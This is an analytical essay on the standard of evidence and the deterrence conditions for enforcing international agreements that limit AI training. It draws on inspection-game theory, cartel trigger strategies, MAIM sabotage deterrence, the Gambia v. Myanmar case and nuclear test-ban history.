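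Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, derived several paradoxes, including that countries use better verification technology less often. Suppose country A's only choice is whether to inspect country B, and inspectors never accuse the innocent. B's payoff from a violation is +10 if it goes undetected and −30 if it is caught, so being caught lowers its payoff by 40. If an inspection finds half of all violations, A has to inspect half the time to cancel B's gain of 10 (0.5 × 0.5 × 40). If it finds all of them, A has to inspect only a quarter of the time.

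The percentages make more sense as a description of how well each side can predict the other, since governments do not choose sanctions by lottery. A would also rarely know B's payoffs this well, so the numbers are less believable than the direction of the result, which is that B has more reason to cheat if it learns that A has become more reluctant to act.

### Better monitoring and a lower prior

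A normally has some evidence. Give it the suspicion score again, and let it choose a cut-off after considering how often B is likely to cheat. Sanctions cost a cheating B 40 and an honest B 15, so B is undecided when

40 × hit rate − 15 × false-alarm rate = 10

With the existing monitoring (a d′ of 2), this happens at a cut-off of 2.67, where the likelihood ratio is 28. A will choose that cut-off only if its evidence threshold is also 28, which requires B to cheat 0.9 percent of the time. The same calculation for other qualities of monitoring gives:

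| d′ | How often B cheats | A's cut-off | Likelihood ratio of a typical violator's score | Posterior after that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no evidence) | 20% | None | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 1.61 | 1.6 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 2.67 | 7.4 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 3.67 | 90 | 3% |

The last two columns show that as monitoring improves, a typical violator's score becomes much stronger evidence, yet A ends up less sure that a state with that score is guilty. O'Neill used a simple model of verification to make this point against officials who wanted unambiguous evidence. A state that finds something suspicious with a good system has reason to trust the finding, but also has reason to doubt that the other side would have dared to cheat under it. A good system may therefore produce more ambiguous evidence than a bad one while deterring more violations.

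A therefore cannot reuse a prior from one monitoring system with another. If it installed better sensors and kept the old prior of 5 percent, it would treat too many honest states as cheats.

B's payoffs also cast doubt on A's 5 percent prior that B is cheating. At A's original cut-off of 1.78, cheating would be worth about −13 to B and honesty about −0.6, so B would not cheat with these payoffs. The prior could still be right if A does not know B's payoffs and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that B either stands to gain far more than 10 from cheating or does not believe that A would act.

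### Announcing the rule in advance

In these games A judges each case as it comes, but it could instead announce a rule before B decides and stick to it. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, noticed that only the inspector can do this. It can openly declare how often it will inspect, but the other side has promised to obey and can hardly declare how often it will cheat.

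The announcement can be valuable even if it doesn't change what A does. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves this for a general game with two choices on each side, and A and B's game without evidence meets the conditions. Suppose A announces that it will act 40 percent of the time, the same rate as before, and uses a lottery that B can check. B then does equally well by cheating or being honest, and would strictly prefer honesty if A raised the rate slightly. With the costs that A's officials assigned to the four outcomes (40, 21, 120 and 1), A's average cost falls from 24.8 to about 9 because it no longer suffers any violations. B is no worse off than before.

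Sanctioning honest states two times in five is hard to defend, but the same idea is more reasonable when A has evidence to act on. If A announces that it will act on any score above a cut-off just below 2.67, a B with the payoffs in the table will comply, and A's average cost falls from about 1.9 to 1.1, including 1 for monitoring. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspections over time in which false alarms are possible, and also concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party complies when the inspector announces its procedures.

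The announced rule is stricter than the one A derived for a fixed prior. It raises the cut-off from 1.78 to 2.67, which reduces false alarms from 3.8 percent of honest cases to 0.4 percent. At a prior of 5 percent, a score of 1.78 would make A 20 percent sure of a violation, and a score of 2.67 would make A 60 percent sure. The hit rate only has to be high enough to deter B, and 25 percent is enough if B has little to gain. Once B is deterred, there are no violations to miss, so the harm from a miss no longer affects A's calculation.

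If B gained 20 from cheating instead of 10 and still lost 40 by being caught, A would have to lower its cut-off to 1.98 to deter it. If B would cheat whatever A announced, A's rule could not affect the number of violations, and the formula for a fixed prior would be the right one. So a government has to judge how much its rule can influence the suspect before it decides which calculation to use.

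### When the announcement is not believed

If A's announced rule deters B from cheating, every alarm is false. When an alarm comes, A's officials will know that punishing B would damage their own trade and that B has almost certainly done nothing, so it would be sensible not to punish B. But if B expects A to reason this way, the announcement does not deter it.

If A sets its cut-off at 1.78 and follows its rule, a cheating B loses about 23 more, on average, than an honest B. Cheating gains B 10, so B is deterred as long as it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that A will follow the rule. With the cut-off at 2.67, B would have to be certain that A will follow the rule.

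Others are most likely to doubt that A will act when acting would hurt A badly. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centre on 60 percent certainty of a violation is hard to believe, because A would obviously regret carrying it out. A record of backing down also makes threats less believable. In 2012 President Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line". A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States blamed the Syrian government but did not carry out the strikes it had threatened. Syria did surrender its declared stockpile under an American and Russian plan, so the threat may have achieved something, but many people concluded that American threats were less credible than before.

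A government can make its announcement more believable by making it harder to do nothing than to act. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did this with a procedure called "snapback". If a party complained of serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back but not to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. But Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that even an automatic penalty depends on other states to carry it out.

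### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose, for simplicity, that sanctions cost B the same whether or not it is guilty, and call that cost the penalty. It includes anything B loses because the sanctions interrupt its cheating. An honest B expects to lose the false-alarm rate times the penalty. A cheating B expects to lose the hit rate times the penalty, but it also has the gain from cheating. Honesty is the better choice when

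(hit rate − false-alarm rate) × penalty > gain from cheating

This is the *deterrence condition*. False alarms weaken deterrence because B has less to lose by cheating if A might punish it anyway. With the running example's monitoring, the condition gives:

| Posterior A requires (at a prior of 5%) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always acts) | 100% | 100% | No penalty is enough |
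| 5% | 84% | 16% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 59% | 3.8% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 32% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 12% | 0.08% | 8.3 |
| 95% | 2.6% | 0.004% | 39 |

If A acts at 20 percent, a penalty of 1.8 times the gain is enough to deter cheating, but under the 95 percent rule the penalty has to be 39 times the gain. Few economic sanctions could do that much harm to a large country, so a state that insists on near-certainty has mostly given up on deterrence.

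The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* complained that American officials in the 1970s had justified relaxed verification standards partly by assuming that the mere possibility of detection would deter violations. By this condition, a small chance of detection can deter if the penalty is enormous or the gain is trivial. But a government that expects superintelligent AI to bring it lasting dominance may think no penalty is as large as 1.8 times the gain, in which case A cannot deter the violation and can only hope to stop it.

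The condition also explains why a single standard of monitoring cannot deter every state equally well. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) reports that the American statistician Carl Bennett said administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem" in trying to use one detection probability for states with different incentives.

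Avenhaus and Krieger also give a version of the condition in which the violator gains more the longer it goes undiscovered. If the only check is a year-end audit that uncovers any violation, a violator that starts on the first day can profit for four quarters, so the sanction has to exceed four times the quarterly gain. Adding one surprise inspection after the first, second or third quarter lowers the sanction needed. The best plan chooses these dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A violator can then expect at most 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, before discovery, so a sanction of 11/6 times the quarterly gain is enough.

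The plan is the same whatever the gain and the sanction are. Avenhaus and Krieger consider this very useful, because inspectors can often only roughly estimate what a violation is worth to the state they are watching. The certain year-end audit is harder to transfer to AI, because no audit is sure to reveal a hidden training run.

A might leave a safety margin because it does not know B's gain. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) mentions one ad hoc approach, maximising "excess deterrence". If A took that to mean making the gap between B's payoffs from honesty and cheating as wide as possible, it would set its cut-off at about 0.5 and sanction 30 percent of honest states at every review. Some margin is sensible, but the largest possible one would leave honest states little reason to stay in the agreement.

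### What honest states pay

A would probably review B regularly, and with a false-alarm rate of 3.8 percent per review, the risk of wrongly accusing an honest B grows with each one. If A reviews B every month and the results are independent, an honest B has a 63 percent chance (0.962^12) of getting through a year without an alarm. A would therefore have a 37 percent chance of wrongly accusing B at least once in a year, and about a 99 percent chance in ten years.

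Verification, as Chayes argues in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, has to deter the would-be violator and also reassure the party that complies. Monthly reviews at this cut-off would do little for the second aim. To keep the yearly risk to an honest state at 5 percent, A would have to allow only 0.4 percent of false alarms at each review, which means a cut-off of 2.63. The hit rate at a single review would fall to 26 percent. That is less damaging than it looks, because a violator faces repeated reviews too:

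| Length of the violation | Chance of at least one alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 26% |
| 2 months | 46% |
| 8 months | 91% |

A can therefore demand strong evidence at each review if violations take a long time. But if better software shortened the training run to two months, more than half of violators would finish without setting off an alarm.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the reviews are independent. Much of what makes an honest state look suspicious, such as a large cloud industry or poor records, will be the same next month. If nothing changed between reviews, the same few honest states would be flagged every time, while a careful violator who passed the first review would pass all the rest. The truth is presumably somewhere between full independence and no change, and A could estimate where by checking how much the scores of states it trusts vary from month to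 month.

Honest states will also change their behaviour to avoid suspicion. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012), an analysis of how much evidence courts should require, calls this the chilling of desirable behaviour. A doctor who fears a mistaken malpractice verdict may turn away risky patients. Similarly, B might abandon a lawful cloud facility because it looks like a training site from above. With monthly reviews and a cut-off of 1.78, an honest B would lose an average of about 6.8 a year to false alarms (12 reviews × a 0.038 chance of a false alarm × a loss of 15 each time). If the facility attracts the reviews, B will do without it unless it is worth more than that. With a cut-off of 2.67, the expected loss falls to 0.7 a year.

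Kaplow argues that the right threshold depends on how many harmful acts a small change in it would deter, how many harmless acts it would discourage, and how much harm or good those acts do. A court should accept weak evidence when the harm is extreme and easily deterred and little harmless activity is at risk, and demand strong evidence in the opposite case. These considerations have almost nothing to do with whether the defendant is more likely guilty than not. For AI agreements, they conflict. The harm could be extreme, which favors a low threshold. But cloud computing is a huge and useful business, and a country that wants superintelligent AI badly enough may be very hard to deter, which both favor a high one.

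According to Kaplow, a stricter standard can even increase the number of mistaken findings. It makes honest people less fearful, so they do more things that look suspicious, and more honest people end up before a court. This seems unlikely in A's case. Moving from the 20 percent rule to the 50 percent rule cuts the false-alarm rate to less than a fifth of its previous level, so the number of suspicious but lawful buildings would have to rise more than fivefold before false alarms became more common. Kaplow's other mechanism is more plausible. If enforcers start investigating only when they see harm, a stricter standard leads to more violations and therefore more investigations, each of which can produce a mistaken finding. A powerful AI model of unknown origin might have this effect, because it would make every state with enough chips a suspect.

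Kaplow also warns against judging a system by its ratio of correct to mistaken findings. If deterrence is perfect, nobody is guilty, so the ratio is zero even if mistakes are very rare. If everyone is guilty, the ratio is infinite even if the court convicts at random, because every conviction is correct. A record of only false alarms after ten years of an AI agreement might therefore mean that the monitoring was useless or that it deterred every violation.

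Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a drug, much like decisions about medical treatment. A's sanctions are partly decisions of this kind, because they are meant to stop a training run that may be under way as well as to deter the next one. The original formula gives the cut-off for stopping the current run, and the deterrence condition gives the cut-off for deterring later ones. When the two cut-offs differ, A has to decide how much of the value of its sanctions comes from each purpose.

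### Cheating in small steps

A published threshold tells honest states what they can safely do, but it tells cheats the same thing. B could break the agreement in several steps, each too small to cause an alarm. Suppose it divides its violation into four equal parts, carried out between successive reviews, and that each part leaves a quarter of the evidence, so d′ is 0.5 instead of 2. With the cut-off at 1.78, each step has only a 10 percent chance of raising an alarm:

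| | Chance of an alarm if B cheats | Chance of an alarm if B is honest | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole violation, one review | 59% | 3.8% | 1.8 |
| Four steps, each review judged separately | 34% | 14% | 4.9 |
| Four steps, scores added together | 47% | 14% | 3.0 |

Going slowly reduces B's risk from 59 percent to 34 percent. A can recover part of the difference by adding up the four scores and judging the total, with the cut-off set to accuse no more honest states than before. But the total is still weaker evidence than a single large violation would have left, because each of the four reviews adds its own random error.

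The steps might also leave no usable evidence. Clymer's satellite classifier missed all four data centres below 10 megawatts in its sample, so B might replace one 10-megawatt site with ten sites of 1 megawatt each. Adding up the ten sites' scores would not help detect the violation if each score is the same as an honest state's.

A penalty that grows with the evidence removes the safe zone just below the threshold. If A suspended a tenth of its chip exports at a score of 1, half at 2 and all of them at 3, B would face a larger penalty as its score rose. But honest states would also be penalized more often, since 16 percent of them score above 1. Small penalties are also usually a poor choice against a single suspected violation, as the comparison of graded responses showed.

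A could also make its inspections unpredictable by publishing how often it inspects but not when. Inspection games achieve this with a lottery. Keeping the evidence threshold secret is less attractive. Secrecy would stop B from aiming just below it, but honest states would not know how to stay clear of it, and nobody could check whether A was following a rule at all.

Von Stengel's model covers a violator who proceeds in steps, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material. The last theft may be the most valuable because it completes a bomb. The inspector cannot inspect in every period, and learns of a theft only by inspecting while it takes place. The inspector would not know how many thefts have already succeeded, but the best inspection schedule does not depend on that number.

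A violator who can count the inspector's visits knows when none are left. Suppose there are three periods and one inspection, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from a successful theft. The inspector should visit in the first period with a probability of 1/4. If it has not, it should visit in the second with a probability of 1/3, and otherwise in the third. When the inspector announces these probabilities in advance, the violator behaves until the visit and then steals in every remaining period. If the visit comes in the first period, the violator steals twice without risk. An AI agreement that allowed each party a fixed number of inspections a year would have the same weakness whenever a party used its last one early. It could avoid this by leaving some chance of another inspection after every visit.

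### Punishment when nobody has cheated

In an agreement that lasts for years, A can also deter B by withdrawing cooperation for a time whenever the evidence crosses a threshold. Game theorists call this a *trigger strategy*. The classic model of it under imperfect monitoring is in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), which considers a cartel whose members agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price could mean that another firm is cheating or that customers are buying less.

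The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition, a price war, for a fixed time and then resume the cartel. A firm that secretly produced more would earn more immediately but would make a price war more likely. If the firms choose the trigger price and the length of the price war well, the extra risk just outweighs the extra profit, and nobody cheats.

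Price wars still happen, because demand sometimes falls. The firms can work out that nobody has cheated, so they know that each price war punishes the innocent. They carry it out anyway because, if they ignored a low price once, every firm would learn that low prices have no consequences, and cheating would become profitable. In Green and Porter's illustration, which uses numbers close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s, a price war happens about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

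This is the same difficulty that makes A's announced rule hard to believe, but here A has a reason to follow the rule. If A let an alarm pass, it would avoid one suspension but lose the deterrent for every month afterwards.

Suppose A reviews B monthly and suspends chip exports for a fixed time after each alarm. A month of cheating is worth 10 to B, and a month of suspension costs it 4. The shortest suspension that deters B depends on the cut-off:

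| Cut-off | Shortest suspension that deters | Average time between suspensions if B is honest | Share of time an honest B spends suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | 6 months | 2.2 years | 18% |
| 2.67 | 11 months | 22 years | 4% |

In both rows B never cheats, so every suspension is a mistake. Demanding stronger evidence and suspending for longer wastes less time. But combining near-certainty with a very long suspension deters B only if B cares enough about the distant future. If B gives each month 2 percent less weight than the month before, avoiding even a permanent suspension is worth only about 200 to B. Under the 95 percent rule, a month of cheating has a 2.6 percent chance of causing a permanent suspension, so B's expected loss is about 5, which is less than the gain of 10.

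In Green and Porter's cartel, every firm sees the same price, so everyone knows when a price war should start and why. The parties to an AI agreement would lack such a shared signal. A's evidence may come from secret sources, and B could easily mistake a suspension for hostility. Downs and Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* describes how states try to influence each other through actions instead of diplomatic messages, but actions can be misread. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, count imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation among the uncertainties that complicate attempts to slow an arms race. A suspension is much less likely to start a quarrel if both sides have written down its trigger and length beforehand than if A improvises it.

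The cartel's firms also expect to compete again next month whatever happens. But if one successful violation of an AI agreement gave B a lasting lead, A might have no later opportunity to punish it. Trigger strategies therefore suit violations that bring a modest advantage, such as exceeding a chip limit by a tenth, better than the final run that produces the banned model.

Negotiators can also reduce the number of mistaken punishments by agreeing to looser limits. Porter found that a cartel does best if its members give up some of their monopoly profit and produce a little more than a monopolist would. They are then less tempted to cheat, so price wars can be rarer or shorter. A slightly higher limit on chips in an AI agreement would also give B less to gain by breaking it. In the example above, if a month of cheating were worth 5 instead of 10, a three-month suspension at a cut-off of 1.78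 would be enough to deter cheating, and an honest B would spend 10 percent of its time suspended instead of 18 percent.

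## Agreeing a standard when states value the errors differently

Firms in a cartel can agree on a trigger price because they all want higher profits. The parties to an AI agreement may fear different things, so two honest governments could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

Suppose State C's leaders believe that superintelligent AI would escape human control and might kill everyone. State D's leaders doubt this. They worry that a mistaken accusation would ruin D's cloud industry, or that a stronger country would use one as a pretext to attack. C, D and State A are negotiating a rule for sanctions that would apply to every party, including themselves:

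| | False-alarm cost (F) | Miss cost (M) | Action probability | Evidence threshold at a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C fears extinction | 20 | 1,980 | 1% | 0.19 |
| A | 20 | 80 | 20% | 4.75 |
| D fears a false accusation | 120 | 40 | 75% | 57 |

If the probability of a violation, given B's building and the missing chips, is 30 percent, C and A would impose sanctions and D would not, though none of them has misread the evidence. In public, D will probably call the evidence inconclusive and C will call it damning, so they will seem to disagree about the facts. A council could check whether they do by asking each member to write down its estimate of the probability before anyone discusses what to do. If the estimates are close, the members disagree about how bad each kind of error would be.

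Better monitoring would still help, because it leaves fewer cases in which the decision depends on how a state values the two errors. With A's existing monitoring (a d′ of 2), C and D would disagree about 43 percent of honest states and 81 percent of violators. If d′ rose to 3, they would disagree about 17 percent of honest states and 42 percent of violators.

Scher and colleagues expect more countries to join an agreement once they understand the risks of AI better. That understanding would also bring D's valuation of the errors closer to C's. This may happen, but the negotiators need a standard before then.

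### When a miss could mean extinction

C's figure of 1,980 is modest for a state that fears extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, because governments impose strict safety measures against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry.

Suppose C counts extinction as a loss of 1,000,000 and thinks that a successful violation would bring a 10 percent chance of extinction, and that sanctions would remove that chance. M is then 100,000, and the action probability is 20/100,020, or 0.02 percent. At a prior of 5 percent, C should sanction every party before collecting any evidence. Even if B passed an inspection that all honest states would pass and only one guilty state in 100 would, C's estimate would fall only to 0.05 percent, still above the action probability. If C treated extinction as an infinite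 loss, any probability above zero would justify sanctions.

Some American officials reasoned similarly after the attacks of September 2001. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to respond to a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty.

When the stakes are high, a 1 percent chance of a violation can justify some response, but not the response that would be right if the violation were certain. If every benefit in the earlier choice between an inspection, a suspension of chip exports and an attack were 100 times larger, then at a probability of 1 percent a suspension would bring an average gain of about 60 and an attack an average loss of about 300. The attack would become the best choice only above 20 percent, but a government that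 treated 1 percent as certainty would attack anyway.

The figure of 0.02 percent also depends on false alarms doing little harm, which is unlikely if C sanctions nearly everyone. Honest states would have little reason to remain in the agreement, and its collapse would bring back the danger C wants to avoid. If each wrongful sanction had a 1 percent chance of destroying the agreement, and collapse also carried a 10 percent chance of extinction, F would rise by 1,000 and the action probability to about 1 percent. An attack could be far worse. Suppose it had a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, which C counts as a loss of 500,000. The average loss would be 10,000 whether or not B is guilty, so F would be at least 10,000 and M would fall to 90,000. The action probability for an attack would then be 10 percent, 500 times the original figure for sanctions.

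An attack also might not prevent the harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay an AI project. It notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. If an attack on B reduced the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent, the benefit would be 10,000, and the risk of war would cancel it, however sure C was of B's guilt.

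The hardest problem is estimating such small probabilities. To apply a threshold of 0.02 percent, analysts would have to distinguish a chance of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000. The nuclear record has too few known violators to support that precision. The chance that the analysts have misunderstood the whole situation is probably larger than either figure. A single invented report, like Curveball's about Iraq, could also push the estimate for any country above the threshold.

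These replies are strong objections to attacks and sweeping sanctions, but much weaker objections to minor steps such as asking questions and requesting inspections. If missing a violation might lead to extinction, C has good reason to take those steps on very slight suspicion, provided it can do so without starting a crisis.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. A country that raced for dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project. Their options would escalate from spying and hidden sabotage to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

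The proposal sets no level of proof. A project is at risk "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The most easily alarmed rival therefore sets the standard for everyone, and if C, A and D were the rivals, the action probability would be C's 1 percent. Hidden sabotage could lower that probability further. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often go wrong on their own, which gives saboteurs cover. A state that can damage an innocent project unnoticed loses little from a false alarm and never has to show its evidence.

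Hendrycks and colleagues want better evidence. They suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help them spare data centres that only serve consumers. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat but has to make a credible threat to get them. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, such as at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where monitoring is more practical, though the world would then give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

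In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025), Jason Ross Arnold raised the broader objection that poor observation would produce both kinds of error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing programme and sabotage it as a bid for superintelligence. It might also miss a new model design that needed few chips, and so fail to act. Arnold gave the example of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model whose release in January 2025 surprised American policymakers and developers. Each government might also attack early because it expected the other to do so, and its threshold for acting would then fall, even with no new evidence about the other's AI.

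Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these errors come from the race to superintelligence and would occur even without MAIM. They argue that MAIM makes the errors less dangerous because states would discuss their limits, start with mild measures and work towards verification. They also expect the dangerous stage of AI development to last months or years, which would leave time to respond.

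They are right that rivals would misread each other anyway. But a doctrine that encourages sabotage can still increase the number of false alarms that end in an attack, so they need to show that the talks and inspections would outweigh this effect. The threat of sabotage would also weaken a sign of hostility that they rely on. They argue that if a country protected its data centres against attack and refused to be transparent, this would amply confirm its hostile intentions. Suppose that without any threat, 90 percent of states seeking dominance would protect their data centres and 10 percent of other states would, a likelihood ratio of 9. If fear of sabotage raised the share of other states doing so to 60 percent, the ratio would drop to 1.5.

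### Five ways to write the standard

A written agreement can at least settle whose threshold counts. Existing institutions and draft treaties do this in different ways:

| Form of the standard | What the accuser needs | Error it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| "Credible evidence" and proportionality | Evidence that the acting state finds credible | False alarms |
| International Court of Justice | "Fully conclusive" evidence for grave charges | Misses |
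| IAEA finding of non-compliance | A broken safeguards rule, and a majority of the board | Misses, mainly through delay |
| Numerical trigger | A measurement above a fixed number | Depends on the number, but misses increase as AI improves |
| Council vote | Enough evidence to persuade a majority or every member | Misses, if every member must agree |

The draft by Scher and colleagues closely parallels *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In both, Article XII lets a state act on credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. The action must be "necessary and proportionate". Judging proportionality means comparing F with M in words rather than numbers, but the article does not say whose values for F and M apply, so C would find almost any response proportionate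 and D would find almost none.

The acting state has to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but not its evidence. The other parties agree not to retaliate if the action meets the article's requirements. These rules make it easier for a state to act on a mistaken suspicion. The main safeguard is the council's review afterwards, which can lead to sanctions against a state that acted wrongly. The *Tentative Draft* also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, so the accuser does not have to prove what the violator intended.

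The International Court of Justice settles legal disputes between states, and proof of intent is central to its genocide cases. In November 2026 it ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, its first such finding against any state. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), the court reaffirmed that genocide requires "fully conclusive" evidence and that the certainty needed depends on how serious the allegation is. In practice, this is the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. United Nations investigators had needed only "reasonable grounds to believe", so the court used their findings with some caution.

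In its judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice also asks whether genocidal intent is the "only reasonable inference" from what Myanmar did. Evidence like A's satellite images could not pass such a test, because B's building could reasonably be a cloud facility.

The court demands stronger evidence for more serious charges, whereas C's reasoning implies demanding less. A serious charge makes it worse to condemn an innocent state, but it usually makes it worse to miss a violation too. A court can give more weight to protecting the innocent because it mostly judges past events and can take its time. The Myanmar case lasted seven years, which is longer than states in an AI agreement could wait, and Amos (2026), in *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD*, reports that the judges still split nine to six.

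The court's emergency orders are a better model. In January 2020, about ten weeks after The Gambia brought the case, the court ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya. It needed only a plausible claim and an urgent risk of irreparable harm to do so. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) lists the phase of the proceedings among the factors that scholars think determine how much proof the court requires. An AI tribunal could likewise require only modest evidence to order B to switch off some chips, and far more to declare B guilty.

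*Findings of non-compliance.* The IAEA's board has no numerical standard of proof. Its standard inspection agreement allows it to report a state to the UN Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone missing. This rule favours false alarms, since an honest state with poor records might fail, but the board has often been slow to act. Iran's secret nuclear sites became public in 2002, but the board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, when it voted 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions. In 2004 it expressed serious concern about South Korea's undeclared experiments but did not find the country in non-compliance. South Korea's work was smaller and its government cooperated, but the board's freedom to weigh such differences also lets members favour their friends.

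A finding can have consequences that its supporters did not vote for. The board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The finding did not authorise the attack, but the sequence would not reassure a government like D's. D might accept a lower standard of proof if the agreement stated that a finding of non-compliance could never justify the use of force.

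Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and require monitoring of groups of more than 16 H100 chips. These limits define a violation precisely, but they don't specify how sure anyone must be that a state has crossed them. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations as the ban would allow, so a proven breach just above the limit might not be especially dangerous.

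A trigger can also apply to the evidence itself. For example, a gap of 5,000 chips in a state's register could automatically lead to an inspection. C and D would not have to agree on a prior, or even on how suspicious the gap was. They would still have to agree on the threshold, and a low one would produce false alarms while a high one would produce misses.

If every member of a council sees the same evidence and votes honestly, the voting rule determines whose threshold applies. With C, A and D as members, the threshold would be 1 percent if any one of them could act alone, 20 percent under majority voting, and 75 percent if the vote had to be unanimous. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus for inspections but no vote for military action. It therefore applies the most cautious member's threshold to inspections, the milder response, and the least cautious member's to military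 action, which is more dangerous. The *Tentative Draft* improves on this by letting a majority of a 15-member council approve inspections.

Both drafts would also limit these inspections to 20 a year in each country, unless the council changed the limit. If a country had 100 suspicious sites, the council would have to save its inspections for the strongest cases, which would raise the threshold of evidence without a vote.

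### Three inspections or seven

Governments have disagreed over such numbers before. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each government's number reflected how much uncertainty it was willing to accept, rather than a seismologist's calculation.

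The technical value of four extra inspections depended on how many tremors remained unexplained. Suppose there were ten a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which ones to inspect at random. Three inspections would have had a 30 percent chance of finding the test, and seven a 70 percent chance. With 100 unexplained tremors, the chances would have been 3 and 7 percent. Neither offer would then have been much use without better seismology.

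The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so the number was not the only reason the talks failed. Each side had worried about the errors that the other's number would allow, and the treaty they signed later that year placed no limit on underground tests.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Gallagher argued that monitoring technology alone cannot determine what counts as "adequate" verification. Scientists can estimate hit rates and false-alarm rates, and these estimates rule out some claims, but political leaders decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. The standard for adequacy is therefore a political settlement that critics can always reopen.

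One way to do so was to point out that a country might cheat by exploding a nuclear bomb in a large underground cavity, which would muffle the test. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical the method was. Opponents of a test ban assumed that it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught, and the science did not determine either side's standard.

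Daley expects a vicious circle in AI agreements. Fear of spying leads governments to restrict inspectors, which leaves more uncertainty about cheating. Domestic opponents then cite that uncertainty to demand a higher standard, which requires more intrusive inspections and increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring can make agreement harder, because software that detects banned training may also reveal a country's military plans or a company's methods. A state like D would count this loss of secrecy against the agreement even if nobody ever accused it of a violation.

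### Rules or discretion

The best time to agree on a standard is before anyone knows who will accuse whom. A government that might end up on either side has a reason to care about both errors. Once one state has accused another, the accuser will want a low threshold and the accused a high one. The argument is weaker for a country with a huge cloud industry, which already knows it is more likely to be suspected.

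An agreed standard also saves time when breakout time is short, makes it harder for officials to keep asking for more proof, and helps deter violations. Daley wants the parties to decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. He also recommends that they test monitoring methods together before their positions harden. An international group of seismologists ran such tests for the nuclear test ban, but the work took two decades. Joint tests for AI would have to run in much shorter cycles.

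Hendrycks and Khoja argue for discretion, saying that deterrence can work without precise red lines and that ambiguity can be useful. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". But a court eventually decides what was reasonable in a particular case, and decided cases build up over time. Rivals in an AI race would have no such court. Ambiguity, like a secret threshold, also leaves honest states unsure what is safe.

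A better argument for discretion is that negotiators cannot foresee every kind of evidence or every advance in AI. Scher and colleagues would hold review conferences every three years. If the computing needed for the banned model fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 between one conference and the next. They therefore let technical staff adjust the limits between conferences, subject to the council's veto. The *Tentative Draft* goes further and lets the agency's director change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

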